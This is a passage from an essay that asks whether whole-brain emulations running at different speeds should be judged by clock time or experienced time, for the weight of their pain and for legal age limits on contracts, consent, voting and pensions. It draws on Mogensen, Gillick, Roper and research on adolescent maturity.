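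The limit disappears if the bursts have no length. Michael St Jules, who has written about animal minds, raised this possibility in an online discussion with Mogensen. We could not add up the durations of instantaneous frames, so we would have to count the frames, and twice as many would mean twice as much pain. Mogensen agreed that this needed more thought, since such a pain would last no time by the clock, yet it must count for something. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, the thesis that defends experienced time, treats instantaneous frames as unlikely.

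### Simone's life at different speeds

Many people think a simulation would settle whether clock time is the right measure of pleasure and pain, without any theory of felt duration. In Mogensen's version, tiny probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman called Simone, from birth to death. Engineers then use the recording to simulate her life several times at different speeds, with one run taking less than an hour and another taking decades. If the simulations are conscious, each copy has exactly the experiences that Simone had, in the same order. It is natural to conclude that the pleasures and pains in each life add up to the same total, which would mean that clock time is the wrong measure.

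Not everyone's intuitions are so clear. *The Value of Time* (2015), a philosophical blog post, describes a case in which God offers you the same life in either of two universes, one of which runs a trillion times as fast as the other. In the fast one, an 80-year life would be over in about 2.5 milliseconds. You would never notice the difference, so it is hard to see how the life could be worse. But if you had to choose between an hour of torture and a second of torture that seemed like an hour, you might choose the shorter one to get it over with.

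Mogensen considers two arguments for treating Simone's copies alike. One is that they could not tell their lives apart, which is close to Tomasik's criterion of subjective indistinguishability. But to judge whether two lives are indistinguishable, we have to decide which moments to compare. If we match them by the clock, after half an hour the fast copy may be middle-aged while the slow one is a newborn, so they are easy to tell apart. If we match them by experienced time, we have already assumed that experienced time is the right measure.

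We could avoid taking sides by calling two experiences indistinguishable if there is any one-to-one matching under which the subject cannot tell the matched moments apart. Mogensen tests this on a mind with a perfectly steady pain and a memory that reaches back only a few milliseconds. In one case the pain lasts one second and in the other it lasts two. He matches each moment *t* of the shorter pain with the moment

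*f*(*t*) = 2*t*

of the longer one. The moment at 0.25 seconds goes with the one at 0.5, and the moment at 0.5 goes with the one at 1. This leaves no moment out, and each pair feels exactly the same. By the definition, then, the pains are indistinguishable, but surely two seconds of pain are worse than one.

This counts against the definition but does not show that experienced time is the wrong measure. If the mind runs at the same speed in both cases, the longer pain also lasts twice as long in experienced time, so both views imply that it is worse. The views differ only if the two-second pain is the one-second pain run at half speed, and then it is much less obvious that the longer pain is worse.

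Pruss (2016), in *Pleasure and pain are discrete*, draws a different lesson from a similar puzzle. One person has an hour of unchanging pleasure. A second has two hours of the same pleasure, and a third has the second person's experiences at double speed, so they fit into one hour. If speed makes no difference, the third life is as pleasant as the second. But the third person's experience also matches the first person's at every moment of the hour, so those two lives seem equally pleasant. It follows that one hour of pleasure is as good as two. Pruss concludes that pleasure cannot be continuous and must come in a finite number of pieces.

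If pain comes in pieces too, Mogensen's matching fails, because 10 pieces cannot be paired one-to-one with 20. A digital emulation goes through a finite number of steps, so its experience might also come in pieces. In an online discussion, Mogensen considered the idea that time itself has smallest units. He replied that these units need not match the frames of experience, and that a slower computer could spread the same computation over more units of time. Someone who accepts Pruss's conclusion can still say that Simone's copies all have the same number of pieces of pleasure and pain.

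The other argument for treating the copies alike is that the computer carries out the same computation each time. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, goes through a sequence of states, and nothing in the model represents how long each state lasts. If the mind is such a computation, the time it takes should make no difference to the experience. Mogensen replies that the model's omission of duration doesn't show that duration has no effect on the mind.

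Critics have long complained that computational theories don't account for the time thinking takes. Defenders usually answer by adding assumptions about how long the brain needs for each operation. Mogensen concludes that a model of experience that leaves out time is probably incomplete.

Bostrom's comparison of a slow emulation to a fast one that keeps pausing complicates the Simone case. One reader of Mogensen's work pointed out that real processors slow down this way, by waiting longer between steps. If the emulation feels nothing during the waits, a slow run contains no more pain than a fast one, even when measured in clock time. Mogensen allows in a note that the case might fail for this reason if experience has gaps. Counting clock time and counting experienced time might then give the same result for two emulations that differ only in the length of these waits.

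### Replies to Mogensen

The replies so far are informal and address the 2023 working paper. No journal seems to have published a response to the 2025 version. St Jules argues that the case for equal treatment does not need a computational theory of the mind. He imagines two identical brains that undergo the same physical events, except that one runs twice as fast, so its signals travel at double speed and its neurons wait half as long between firings. In his view, any plausible theory should imply that the two brains have equally good or bad experiences.

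Mogensen answered that the same objection applies. If we treat the brains as equal because our model of them lists the events but omits their timing, we are again drawing a conclusion from a gap in the model. St Jules asked what such a model fails to explain. Mogensen replied that it fails to explain only that experience unfolds in time, and he accepted that we might doubt whether this matters ethically. He considered the argument from the model a bad reason to think the two brains have equal value, but he did not claim that their value differs.

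That leaves St Jules in a fairly good position, because he can start from the judgement that the two brains suffer equally, without inferring anything from a model. Many people will share that judgement. Mogensen can ask for an explanation of it, but he offers no independent reason to think it false.

*The Subject in Subjective Time* tries to supply the explanation. It begins with an arcade game, borrowed from a television cartoon, in which the player lives through decades in a few minutes. Suppose you wake up and learn that your whole life so far has been one such game. It would be hard to accept that your life had mattered only as much as a few minutes of equally pleasant play. Your life would also seem to matter more than a short game that merely left you with false memories of having lived for decades. But according to the essay, it is difficult to say why, since you wake up from both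 games with the same memories.

The thesis answers with a formula for its "subject view", the idea that well-being is something that happens to a subject. Let *E*(*t*) be how good or bad the person's experience is at clock time *t*, and *T*(*t*) how much of their mental life has gone by. Measuring by the clock gives ∫*E*(*t*)d*t*. The subject view multiplies each moment by the rate at which mental life is passing:

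∫*E*(*t*)*T*′(*t*)d*t*

For an emulation that runs at a steady speed, *T*′ equals *k*. If *k* = 100, a pain of intensity 5 that lasts one clock hour comes to 5 on the first measure and 500 on the second.

Mogensen objected that this identifies the person with their thoughts, when feelings have at least as good a claim to be who we are. The thesis replies that it is odd to measure feelings by the clock. If we slow a brain down, it takes longer to process the same quantity of a hormone, but we don't say that it has processed more. We would get a larger total if we measured the hormone in the brain every second and added up the measurements, but that would count the same molecules repeatedly. The thesis suggests that measuring experience by clock time makes the same mistake.

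This is a good reply, although it assumes that experience comes in amounts, as a hormone does. The thesis itself names unchanging mental states as a possible counterexample, because nothing seems to flow through them. But in a brain or an emulation, even a steady pain probably depends on neurons that keep firing, so there would still be activity to count.

Schukraft argued that if we care how intense a shock feels and not about its voltage, we should care about felt duration too. Mogensen also replies to this argument in *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, a summary of the working paper, using the example of touching a hot stove. How long your hand stays on the stove is like the voltage, and how long the burning sensation lasts is like the felt intensity. We do care how long the sensation lasts, but we can measure that by the clock.

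Mogensen estimates a 10–30% chance that species have morally relevant differences in their speed of experience, compared with Schukraft's 70%, though Mogensen calls his views on this unstable. His estimate is lower because he is more doubtful that differences in speed matter morally, though he is no more doubtful than Schukraft that they exist. His figures imply that we should give less weight than Schukraft would to pied flycatchers and fast digital minds, and more to leatherback turtles.

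If clock time were the right measure, some of the earlier verdicts about emulations would no longer hold. A technician who could treat either a human or an emulation running at *k* = 1,000 would have no reason to treat the emulation first. An operator could make a headache that feels an hour long to the emulation almost harmless by running the emulation through it in 3.6 seconds, even though the emulation would notice no improvement.

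### Felt duration and the speed of the computation

Mogensen treats Shulman and Bostrom as relying on felt duration when they say that fast digital minds could have enormous amounts of well-being. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky use "subjective time" to mean experienced time, not felt duration. We can see how much the measures differ by comparing one clock hour of steady pain for a human with the same hour for an emulation at *k* = 1,000. The emulation might watch the outside world through a camera or live in a virtual room that runs at the emulation's speed.

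| | Human | Emulation with a camera | Emulation in a virtual room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time in pain | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Experienced time in pain | 1 hour | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Speed of thought compared with the events it perceives | Normal | 1,000 times normal | Normal |
| Frames per clock hour, if experience has frames | Normal | 1,000 times normal | 1,000 times normal |

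Unlike *k*, the ratio of the speed of thought to the speed of perceived events depends on what the emulation is looking at. Switching from the camera to the virtual room would bring that ratio back to normal without slowing the program. A defender of experienced time can therefore accept Mogensen's argument that the ratio is irrelevant to pain. The number of frames is closer to what Bostrom and Yudkowsky mean, because it rises with *k*. But *The Subject in Subjective Time* points out that extra frames without faster mental processing would only give a sharper picture of the same events.

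Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, gives another reason to distinguish the measures. A creature could process a lot of information without an inner clock to track time. It would then have no sense of how long anything took, however fast its mind worked. Lee concludes that the rate of processing may help cause a feeling of duration but cannot be that feeling.

Lee nevertheless shares some of Mogensen's doubts. He agrees that if someone doubled the speed of your brain before an hour of pain, it would be common sense to prefer an hour at the normal speed. But he also thinks that experience over time is only a series of very short experiences, and at each moment the two pains feel equally intense. He finds no difference between the pains themselves that would justify the preference, and he admits that this is a problem for almost any theory that counts pleasure and pain.

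Mogensen's objections to the two theories of felt duration therefore mostly don't apply to experienced time. The Simone case does apply directly, since the copies differ only in *k*, but there he rebuts arguments for equal treatment and gives none for unequal treatment. Defenders of experienced time still need to explain why the amount of processing matters. They can say that it measures how much experience there is, but someone who starts by measuring experience in clock time will want to know why processing is the right measure. Mogensen accepts that some other theory might answer his objections, and writes, "I have no proof to the contrary."

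### What follows for age limits

Suppose Mogensen is right, and also that clock time is the correct measure of pain. Ana, who was scanned at 10, has lived through ten years in 36.5 days. A toothache that lasted an experienced week would then count as less than two hours of pain. But if she practised the piano every experienced day, she would still have had 3,650 sessions, and each would have changed her simulated synapses as it would have at *k* = 1. She would play like someone with ten years of practice, provided the model captured how people learn.

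Whether Ana may sign a contract depends on what she understands and how well she can judge her own interests. Both depend on what she has learned, and learning builds up with experienced time whether or not experienced time makes pain worse. Mogensen's argument therefore has no implications for her right to sign. Likewise, how well she plays the piano doesn't show that he is wrong about her toothache.

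His argument would matter for rules meant to limit suffering, such as a cap on how long an operator may keep an emulation at unpleasant work. A cap of eight hours by the clock would allow 800 experienced hours at *k* = 100, and we would have to decide whether that was 100 times as bad as an ordinary working day. Most age limits on contracts, votes and medical consent depend instead on whether someone is mature enough to decide. Ten years of piano lessons could make Ana an excellent pianist but leave her with the self-control of a 10-year-old.

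## The view that age limits should follow maturity

Most age limits use a birthday as a stand-in for maturity, which is harder to measure. Legislators choose 18 because most people can run their own affairs by about then, and because a birth certificate is easy to check. The maturity view holds that age limits should depend on the abilities the birthday stands for. Where birthdays are not good evidence of those abilities, as with emulations, it says we should look for better evidence. Of the four ages, this view favours developmental age.

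### What age limits are for

Age limits on contracts and medical consent are about the capacity to decide. Someone who takes out a loan or agrees to an operation should understand what they are agreeing to and be able to weigh it against their other interests. If they can't, a parent or guardian usually decides for them.

Age limits on work mainly exist to prevent exploitation. A 12-year-old may be able to pack boxes, but an employer could easily push a child into long hours and low pay, and the job would compete with school. Criminal law holds children less responsible because they understand less of what they are doing and have less control over it. Voters need some understanding too, but nobody loses the vote for voting unwisely, and people have the vote partly so that politicians take notice of their interests.

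Maturity does not explain all of this. Children are easy to exploit partly because they depend on adults for food and shelter, and a fully mature emulation would depend even more on whoever owned its computer. Ben, at 30, might need protection from his employer as much as any child. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that digital people would have no legal rights by default, and that almost nobody has tried to work out what their rights should be. It suggests some minimum standards, such as allowing a sentient digital mind to refuse tasks for good reasons. Such protections would apply at any age.

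### Gillick and Roper

The House of Lords examined the reason for an age limit in *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another* (1985). Government guidance allowed doctors, in exceptional cases, to prescribe contraception to a girl under 16 without her parents' consent. Mrs Gillick, a mother of five daughters, asked the courts to declare the guidance unlawful. The Court of Appeal agreed with her and favoured a fixed limit of 16, reasoning that the law should be certain.

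The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, reversed that decision. Lord Fraser thought it verged on the absurd to say that a 15-year-old could not agree to have a broken arm set. Lord Scarman held that the parents' right to decide about treatment ends once the child has enough understanding and intelligence to fully grasp what the doctor proposes. He reasoned that parents have this right because they have a duty to protect the child, so it lasts only as long as the child needs protection. He objected to imposing "fixed limits where nature knows only a continuous process", and accepted that avoiding them would create some uncertainty.

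Doctors apply the test to a particular child and a particular decision. A more serious decision requires more understanding, according to ABDO's *Gillick Competence*, guidance for opticians. Age still matters, because doctors can presume that a patient of 16 or over has the capacity to consent but have to assess a younger one, according to the MDU's *Gillick competence*, written for doctors.

The U.S. Supreme Court also reasoned from maturity but settled on a fixed age. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), it ruled by five votes to four that the Constitution forbids the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of 18. The defendant had planned and committed a murder at 17, and a Missouri court had sentenced him to death. Justice Kennedy's opinion relied on three general differences between juveniles and adults: juveniles are more often reckless, they are more open to outside pressure and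 less able to escape it, and their characters are still forming. He argued that even a terrible crime is therefore poor evidence of what kind of adult a juvenile will become.

Missouri argued that jurors could take youth into account case by case. The Court thought this too risky, because the brutality of a crime could lead them to disregard any argument based on youth. At Simmons's own trial, the prosecutor had told the jury that Simmons's age made him more frightening. Kennedy added that even expert psychologists find it hard to tell passing immaturity from permanent corruption. He accepted that some people under 18 are more mature than some adults will ever be, but he thought the law had to draw a line somewhere.

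Both courts treated age as evidence of maturity, but they differed over how far to trust an individual assessment. The stakes explain much of this difference, because a doctor's mistake about a patient's maturity can do real harm, but a jury's mistake about a defendant's maturity may lead to his execution.

### Calm reasoning and self-control

The age at which people become as mature as adults depends on which kind of maturity psychologists measure. In *Adolescents’ Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019) tested more than 5,200 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries, including China, Colombia, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. They distinguished "cold" cognition (reasoning in calm conditions) from "hot" cognition (judgement under emotion, temptation or pressure).

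The researchers measured cognitive capacity with tests of working memory and verbal fluency, such as repeating a string of digits backwards or naming as many words as possible in a minute. To measure psychosocial maturity, which includes self-restraint, they had participants answer questions about resisting their friends' influence, choose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, play a card game in which some decks lose money over time, and solve a puzzle that rewards thinking before the first move.

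Cognitive capacity rose steeply from age 10 and changed little after 16. Psychosocial maturity rose more slowly and was still rising after 18. Age accounted for 92% of the variation in cognitive capacity, which is high for a few short tests. It accounted for only 9% of the variation in psychosocial maturity, and some of the rest must be measurement noise. Even so, age seems to be weak evidence of a person's self-control.

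The results for cognitive capacity were similar in every country except Jordan, but those for psychosocial maturity varied much more. Psychosocial maturity had no significant relationship with age in Jordan and Kenya, levelled off in the twenties in the United States, and declined after the mid-twenties in Colombia. An earlier study by Steinberg and others had found the gap between cognitive and psychosocial maturity in more than 900 people, according to *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context*.

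The gap therefore looks real, but the study does not establish the age at which self-control reaches adult levels. In the combined sample, psychosocial maturity rose in a straight line up to age 30, so any cut-off is partly a matter of choice. The researchers also tested people one at a time, at home or at school, so the results are only limited evidence of how a teenager behaves among friends or in a police interview.

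The study's main limitation for emulations is that it cannot separate brain development from experience. A 25-year-old has an older brain than a 15-year-old and ten more years of practice at making decisions. *Ultrasonic bone age fractionates cognitive abilities in adolescence* partly separates the two by using skeletal maturity as a measure of biological age. Among adolescents of the same calendar age, those with more mature bones had better working memory and processed information faster. Adolescents who had lived longer had better verbal abilities, however mature their bones were. This suggests that someone could gain years of knowledge without gaining an adult's working memory. But bones are an indirect guide to the brain, and these results do not cover self-control.

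Biological development does not improve judgement at every step. *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index* reports that, among 141 children followed through adolescence, boys in advanced puberty had weaker self-control and took more risks than other boys of their age. An emulation whose model included puberty but left out the slower changes that follow might have worse judgement than it had as a child.

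### Different ages for different purposes

Icenogle and colleagues conclude that a single age of majority fits the evidence badly. They propose one boundary at about 16 for decisions that people can make calmly and without pressure, and another at 18 or later for situations where emotion, haste or other people may distort their judgement. They add that lawmakers should consider the science but not base the age on it alone.

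Consent to planned surgery would fall under the lower boundary, since the patient can take advice and think it over. A contract signed in front of a pushy salesman might belong under the higher one. Most crimes would also fall under the higher one, but Simmons's fits less well. He discussed the murder with friends beforehand and told them they could get away with it because they were minors, which looks more like calm reasoning than a loss of self-control. The case for treating him as less blameworthy therefore has to rest more on his unformed character and his openness to bad influences.

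Voting is a current example in the United Kingdom, where 16- and 17-year-olds can already vote in devolved elections in Scotland and Wales. The Representation of the People Bill would lower the voting age from 18 to 16 for all other elections. The Bill has passed the House of Commons but is not yet law. BOVF's *Overseas voting debated in the House of Lords* (2026), from a group for British voters abroad, describes peers debating the Bill in committee on 24 November 2026.

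Maturity hardly features in the government's case for votes at 16. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Votes at 16* (2026) argues that today's decisions will affect young people for their whole lives, and that voting early will build a lasting habit. The Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Votes at 16* (2026) offers some evidence for the second claim, though the society campaigns for the change. It reports that people in Austria, Scotland and Germany who got the vote at 16 or 17 were more likely to keep voting into their twenties than people who first voted at 18.

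Amendments listed in the UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) would keep the voting age at 18, which is also the minimum age for standing for the Commons, or hold a referendum. Another would set it at 17, to make ministers explain why they chose 16. *UK Government accused of gerrymandering over plans to lower voting age* (Llewelyn, 2026) reports the complaint that the government is "gerrymandering the franchise", or choosing its voters for party advantage.

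The psychological evidence gives some support to a voting age of 16. Voters have weeks to decide, and they mark the ballot in private. But being able to repeat digits backwards is weak evidence that someone understands an election. *Lord Pack's amendment, After Clause 84*, proposed in the UK Parliament, would check this more directly by requiring an independent review of matters including how well the new voters understand how to vote and how officials count the votes.

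### Ana and Clara

If Ana's brain has matured during her ten experienced years, she counts as an adult under the maturity view. On this view, she should be allowed to sign contracts, refuse changes to her software and vote, even though she is 10 according to her birth certificate.

If her brain has not matured, she is still a child, though a very well-informed one. She may know more law than most adults who sign contracts but still give in easily to pressure. Her working memory may also have stayed at a 10-year-old's level, and then she would fall short on calm reasoning as well as self-control. She should therefore keep a child's protections, even after another ten experienced years.

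In 1860, Chief Justice Cockburn called it "most dangerous" to think that a girl's "intellectual precocity" could lower the age at which she could choose for herself, because such precocity could lead her into harm. Lord Scarman, who quoted this in the House of Lords, said that no modern judge would dismiss a teenage girl's intelligence in such terms. Cockburn's worry applies more to Ana than to the girls he had in mind, since the gap between her knowledge and her judgement could be much wider than in any biological child. She might still pass the Gillick test for simple decisions she fully understands.

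If Ana committed a crime without having matured, only part of the reasoning in Roper would help her. She would be less to blame than an adult, for the same reasons as any child. But the U.S. Supreme Court also relied on the fact that young people usually grow out of their recklessness, which Ana would not do unless somebody changed her model.

Clara's case is simpler. Her birth certificate makes her 26, but on the maturity view she is still 16, give or take five weeks. If the voting age is lowered to 16, she will be old enough to vote by every measure except her run age of 10, which nobody would use for this purpose. Even if she is mature enough to decide calmly, she may find it hard to vote well, because at *k* = 1/100 a six-week election campaign lasts only about ten hours for her.

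| | Ana, if her brain has not matured | Ana, if it has | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A child's limits | Full capacity | A 16-year-old's limits |
| Medical consent in England | Only for what she fully understands | Full capacity | Presumed capable |
| Crime | Less to blame | An adult's responsibility | Less to blame |
| Work | A child's limits | An adult's freedom | A 16-year-old's limits |
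| UK general election | No vote | A vote | A vote if the Bill passes |

### When nobody knows

If the laboratory doesn't know whether Ana has matured, the usual advice is to protect her as a child, because treating a child as an adult tends to do more harm than the reverse. A child who signs away her future earnings, or her right to refuse changes to her own mind, may never get them back, while an adult wrongly stopped from signing can usually sign later.

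We can make the argument more exact. Let *p* be the probability that Ana is mature, *H* the harm of treating her as an adult if she is a child, and *W* the harm of treating her as a child if she is an adult. Protecting her does less expected harm when

(1 − *p*)*H* > *pW*

which is the same as

*p* < *H* / (*H* + *W*)

If *H* is four times *W*, we should protect her unless we are at least 80% sure that she is mature. If the two harms are equal, we need to be only 50% sure.

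The argument is strongest when a mistake is irreversible, as it was in Roper. It is weaker in medicine, where refusing treatment can also do lasting damage. The guidance in Gillick warned that some young people would stop asking for medical advice if doctors could not keep their consultations confidential. The threshold should therefore vary with the decision, much as the level of understanding doctors look for does.

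How long the protection lasts should also matter. A biological teenager whose maturity we underestimate becomes a legal adult within a few years without having to prove anything, but Ana has no date on which that will happen. If officials demand proof of maturity and nobody can agree on what would prove it, a capable adult could remain a legal minor for ever.

Her speed makes this worse. Suppose a bad contract would do 20 units of harm to an immature Ana, and each experienced year of being kept a minor does 1 unit of harm to a mature one. She runs at *k* = 100. If officials review her case after one clock month, she waits 8.3 experienced years, and the threshold is 20 / 28.3, or about 71%. If they review it after a clock year, she waits 100 experienced years, and the threshold falls to 20 / 120, or about 17%. The numbers are invented, and an immature Ana with all of an adult's freedoms for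 a century might sign many bad contracts. But if caution keeps a mature Ana a minor for decades, we can't treat it as the safe default.

If the laboratory acts as Ana's guardian and profits from her work, it has a reason to keep finding her immature. Lawmakers could have someone independent assess her maturity and schedule the reviews in experienced time. They could also borrow from the English rule on medical consent and presume, after a certain number of experienced years, that she is capable unless someone shows otherwise. That presumption would be risky if her model cannot mature at all. Giving every emulation the right to refuse tasks would reduce the risk, because an emulation wrongly judged to be an adult would then be exposed to less harm.

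### Testing individuals

Any of these arrangements would need some way to assess Ana, and individual tests are known to be open to bias. The prosecutor in Roper argued that Simmons's youth should count against him, and an examiner who finds fast emulations unsettling might treat Ana similarly. Standard tests could help, but only if they measure the same thing in everyone. Icenogle and colleagues had to drop three items from their questionnaire on peer influence before its results were comparable across countries, even though all their participants were biological humans.

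A good test would also be hard to design. *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index* combines measures of self-control, risky decision-making and emotional processing to estimate an adolescent's age to within about ten months. The estimates correlate with real age at *r* = 0.71, so they account for about half of its variation (0.71² ≈ 0.5). A score like this might show that Ana performs like an average 14-year-old, but we would still have to decide whether an average 14-year-old should be able to sign the contract in front of Ana.

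Ana could also prepare for a test in ways that no teenager can. With a week's notice she would have 700 experienced days to practise, and her operators could try out answers on copies of her. Examiners could respond by changing the tasks without warning, or by reviewing her behaviour over several experienced years, because self-control is harder to fake for that long. But such a review would mean going through the records of her life, and perhaps of her thoughts, which is far more intrusive than asking for a birth certificate.

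Examining the software first may avoid some of this. Its builders could find out, without reading anyone's memories, whether the model includes the changes that make a brain mature, and the answer would apply to everyone who runs on it. If the model lacks those changes, Ana has probably not matured, but if it includes them, the examiners still need to find out whether she has.

Perhaps the most serious objection is that some adults would fail the test. Nobody makes a reckless 40-year-old pass a test of self-control before signing a lease, so it seems unfair to require one of Ana. A defender of testing can reply that a 40-year-old's age is already evidence of maturity, whereas Ana's is not, and that asking her for different evidence does not hold her to a higher standard. This reply is strong for calm reasoning, which follows age closely, but weak for self-control, because age accounted for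 so little of the variation in it. To be fair, the pass mark should be one that nearly all biological adults could reach, even if it is well below their average.

Individual tests of maturity are hardest to defend for voting, because a government can gain or lose an election depending on who passes. A doctor, by contrast, gains nothing by finding a patient immature. Changing the voting age by two years has already brought accusations of gerrymandering, and ministers could adjust a maturity test much less visibly.

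## The view that the law should keep to the calendar

On the calendar view, courts and officials should go on using one public date of birth for everybody, including emulations. A date of birth is a poor guide to anyone's self-control, but people could practise for a test of maturity, and a minister could adjust its pass mark before an election. Avoiding these problems is worth some loss of accuracy on this view, even though some people will be more or less mature than their date of birth suggests.

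### One public date

*Legal Age* (Boni-Saenz 2022) compares calendar age with biological age, which researchers estimate from signs such as chemical marks on DNA, and with the age that a person feels. An official needs only a birth certificate and the current date to work out someone's calendar age. Nobody has to update the record, because everyone's calendar age rises at the same rate. Legislators can set an exact age in law, so a 17-year-old knows exactly when she will be able to vote.

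Biological age and felt age do worse on all of these points. A biological test can cost several hundred dollars, scientists keep revising the measures, and each result goes out of date. Reporting a felt age costs nothing, but people could lie about it for gain. Boni-Saenz takes both measures seriously for adults, but he thinks the case for calendar age is much stronger for children, because their bodies change quickly and the adults around them could influence how old they say they feel.

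He also considers a compromise in which adults take a biological test every ten years and add calendar years in between. An emulation at *k* = 100 would experience 1,000 years between tests.

Calendar age is easier to check independently than experienced age. Ana's date of birth is in a public register that the laboratory does not control. An engineer can read her experienced age off a log, but the log belongs to the laboratory, so an official who doubted that she had lived through ten years would have to trust the laboratory's records or inspect its machines.

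### Adults in three days

A calendar rule would also stop people from running emulations fast to get them legal rights sooner. If experienced age decided who could vote, a party with enough hardware could start thousands of 10-year-old emulations at *k* = 1,000, and they would all turn 18 in less than three days. If it also decided who got a pension, a 30-year-old emulation running at that speed could qualify at 67 after about two weeks. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) mentions the wider worry that giving political rights to billions of artificial beings controlled by companies or governments could skew elections. Under a calendar rule, a 10-year-old emulation would have to wait eight calendar years to vote, whatever its speed, which is long enough for voters and courts to notice what the party is doing.

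However, if an emulation's calendar age is counted from the birth of the person whose brain was scanned, a company can get around this protection by copying Ben a million times, because each copy would immediately be 81. Limiting manufactured voters would therefore require a rule about copies as well as age.

An operator can also get around a calendar rule by waiting. Ben's file aged 50 calendar years in storage, at almost no cost, while he experienced nothing. They could scan a group of 10-year-olds, store the files for a decade and start them as legal adults who still have the minds of 10-year-olds. That is slower than turning up the speed, but worse for the children, because they would lose a child's protections without having lived a day longer.

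### Whether unequal treatment evens out

Rules that treat people differently because of their age look like discrimination, and the usual defence is that they balance out over a lifetime. A 17-year-old who cannot vote will probably be able to later, and every 40-year-old voter was once 17. A rule that barred women from voting would not balance out in this way. Gosseries (2014), in *What Makes Age Discrimination Special?*, calls the idea "complete-life neutrality" and combines it with three other accounts of why age is special, including that it is a reliable proxy for other things. In *Age, Time, and Discrimination*, Boni-Saenz observes that when we compare people of different ages, we are always also comparing someone with their own past or future self.

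In *Justice Across Ages*, a reply to critics of her book of the same name, Bidadanure (2023) explains that principles of fair distribution usually concern the benefits people enjoy over their complete lives. A government may therefore spend more on one age group than on another for a while, as long as successive age groups benefit fairly over time. In her own view, justice also requires, among other things, that people of different ages be able to live together as equals now.

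The argument that everyone puts up with the rule for a similar time works well enough when people experience time at about the same rate, but Ana runs at *k* = 100. She is 10.1 by the calendar, so she must wait 7.9 years to turn 18, and she will experience that wait as 790 years. A biological child of the same age will experience it as 7.9. If Ana has matured, she will spend those 790 years as a competent adult who cannot sign a contract.

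A defender of the calendar can reply that the rule treats Ana rather well when her time as a minor is measured as a share of her whole life. If she runs at *k* = 100 until she is 80 by the calendar, she will live through 7,010 years. She will be a minor for the first 810 of them, or about 12% of her life, compared with 22.5% for a biological person who dies at 80.

Ana might reasonably answer that this does not help her now. Her computer could fail or her operators could switch her off. If that happened after five clock years, she would have lived for 510 years, all of them as a minor. The complete-lives argument has the same difficulty with biological people who die young, but a child who dies at 15 has not spent centuries as a capable adult without an adult's rights. Bidadanure's requirement that people live as equals in the present also counts against making Ana wait, however long her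 adult life turns out to be.

Clara has the opposite problem. She was 16 at her scan and turned 18 two clock years later, but she had lived through only about a week in that time. Because the law went by the calendar, she became an adult and lost a child's protections before she had time to outgrow the need for them.

### Pensions

Upper age limits go wrong in the same way. The British state pension age is rising to 67. The table shows each person's experienced age at two calendar ages, if Ana and Clara keep their present speeds.

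| | Experienced age at calendar age 18 | Experienced age at calendar age 67 |
|---|---|---|
| A biological person | 18 | 67 |
| Ana | 810 | 5,710 |
| Ben | 18 | 30 |
| Clara | 16 | 16.5 |

Clara would draw a pension as a teenager. Ben turned 67 while his file was in storage, so he would qualify on the day he restarted, having worked only as long as a 30-year-old. Ana could finish a 40-year career in 146 days and then wait more than 50 calendar years for her first payment.

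Many countries also require people to contribute for a minimum number of years before they qualify for a pension. This would exclude Ben and Clara, since neither has worked for long. It would not help Ana unless officials counted her contributions in experienced years, but then a fast emulation could earn a full pension in a few calendar months. Ana's pension might also have no natural end if her model does not age.

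People retire partly because work gets harder as their bodies wear out, and a pension age set by the calendar is only a proxy for that. But a pension scheme also has to balance payments against contributions each calendar year, and paying pensions by experienced age could ruin it. Using the calendar protects the budget but sends some of the money to people who have hardly started work, so a scheme for emulations would probably need a test of need or ability to work, with calendar age as a fallback.

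### Changing one's legal age

A few people have already asked courts for a legal age that differs from their calendar age. In 2018 Emile Ratelband, a Dutch "positivity guru" of 69, asked a court in Arnhem to move his date of birth forward by 20 years. He said he felt 49 and that his official age held him back in finding work and love. He offered to give up his pension until he qualified again.

The court refused to change Emil Ratelband's date of birth. According to De Rechtspraak's *District court refuses to amend Emil Ratelband's date of birth* (2018), its main reason was that many rights and duties, such as voting and attending school, depend on age, and these age requirements would become meaningless if people could change their date of birth. The court added that 20 years of records would vanish from the public registers, and that Ratelband was free to feel 20 years younger and act accordingly.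 The New Zealand Law Society's *Dutchman's legal bid to become 20 years younger dismissed* reports a further reason, that a date of birth reflects an actual event.

Ratelband had lived 69 years by both the calendar and his own experience, and his only grounds for claiming to be younger were his feelings and his fitness. Ana's claim is better because she has lived ten years that her birth certificate leaves out. Boni-Saenz describes a 2017 Minnesota case that is closer to Clara's. A man asked to change his birth date because mental illness had deprived him of a normal adolescence, and he identified as 5 to 15 years younger than he was. The court did not doubt him, but found that state law gave it no power to make the change.

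In *A Moral Case for Legal Age Change*, Räsänen argues that people should be allowed to change their legal age if they genuinely feel a different age, their biological age differs significantly from their calendar age, and the change would probably reduce age discrimination they would otherwise face. He argues that people should be able to escape severe discrimination unless the consequences are excessive, and that the consequences would not be excessive in these cases.

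Räsänen is thinking of people who want to be younger, like Ratelband. He considers the objection that becoming legally older could be psychologically dangerous, because nobody knows in advance what being that age is like. This would not worry Ana much, since she has already lived for 20 years. She meets his second condition only if her brain has matured. It is doubtful that she meets the third, because a rule that stops children from signing contracts is not obviously the kind of discrimination he describes.

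Emulations pose a bigger problem for Räsänen's answer to fraud. Someone might ask to raise their legal age just to collect a pension, so he proposes that doctors and psychologists examine the applicant's motives. With an emulation, the person with the bad motive may be the operator. If an operator sped up ten thousand emulations so that they reached adulthood in time to vote in an election, they could all truthfully say that they felt grown up.

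Saad, in *Against the nihilism of 'legal age change'*, objects that Räsänen is arguing for deception. Simkulet (2019), in *On legal age change*, suggests restricting access to people's birth dates instead, to protect them from ageism without changing the record. That might have helped Ratelband with employers, but it would not help Ana, who is held back by the rule itself rather than by prejudice. Räsänen replied in *Further defence of legal age change* (2019) that such objections do not show that a change should never be allowed.

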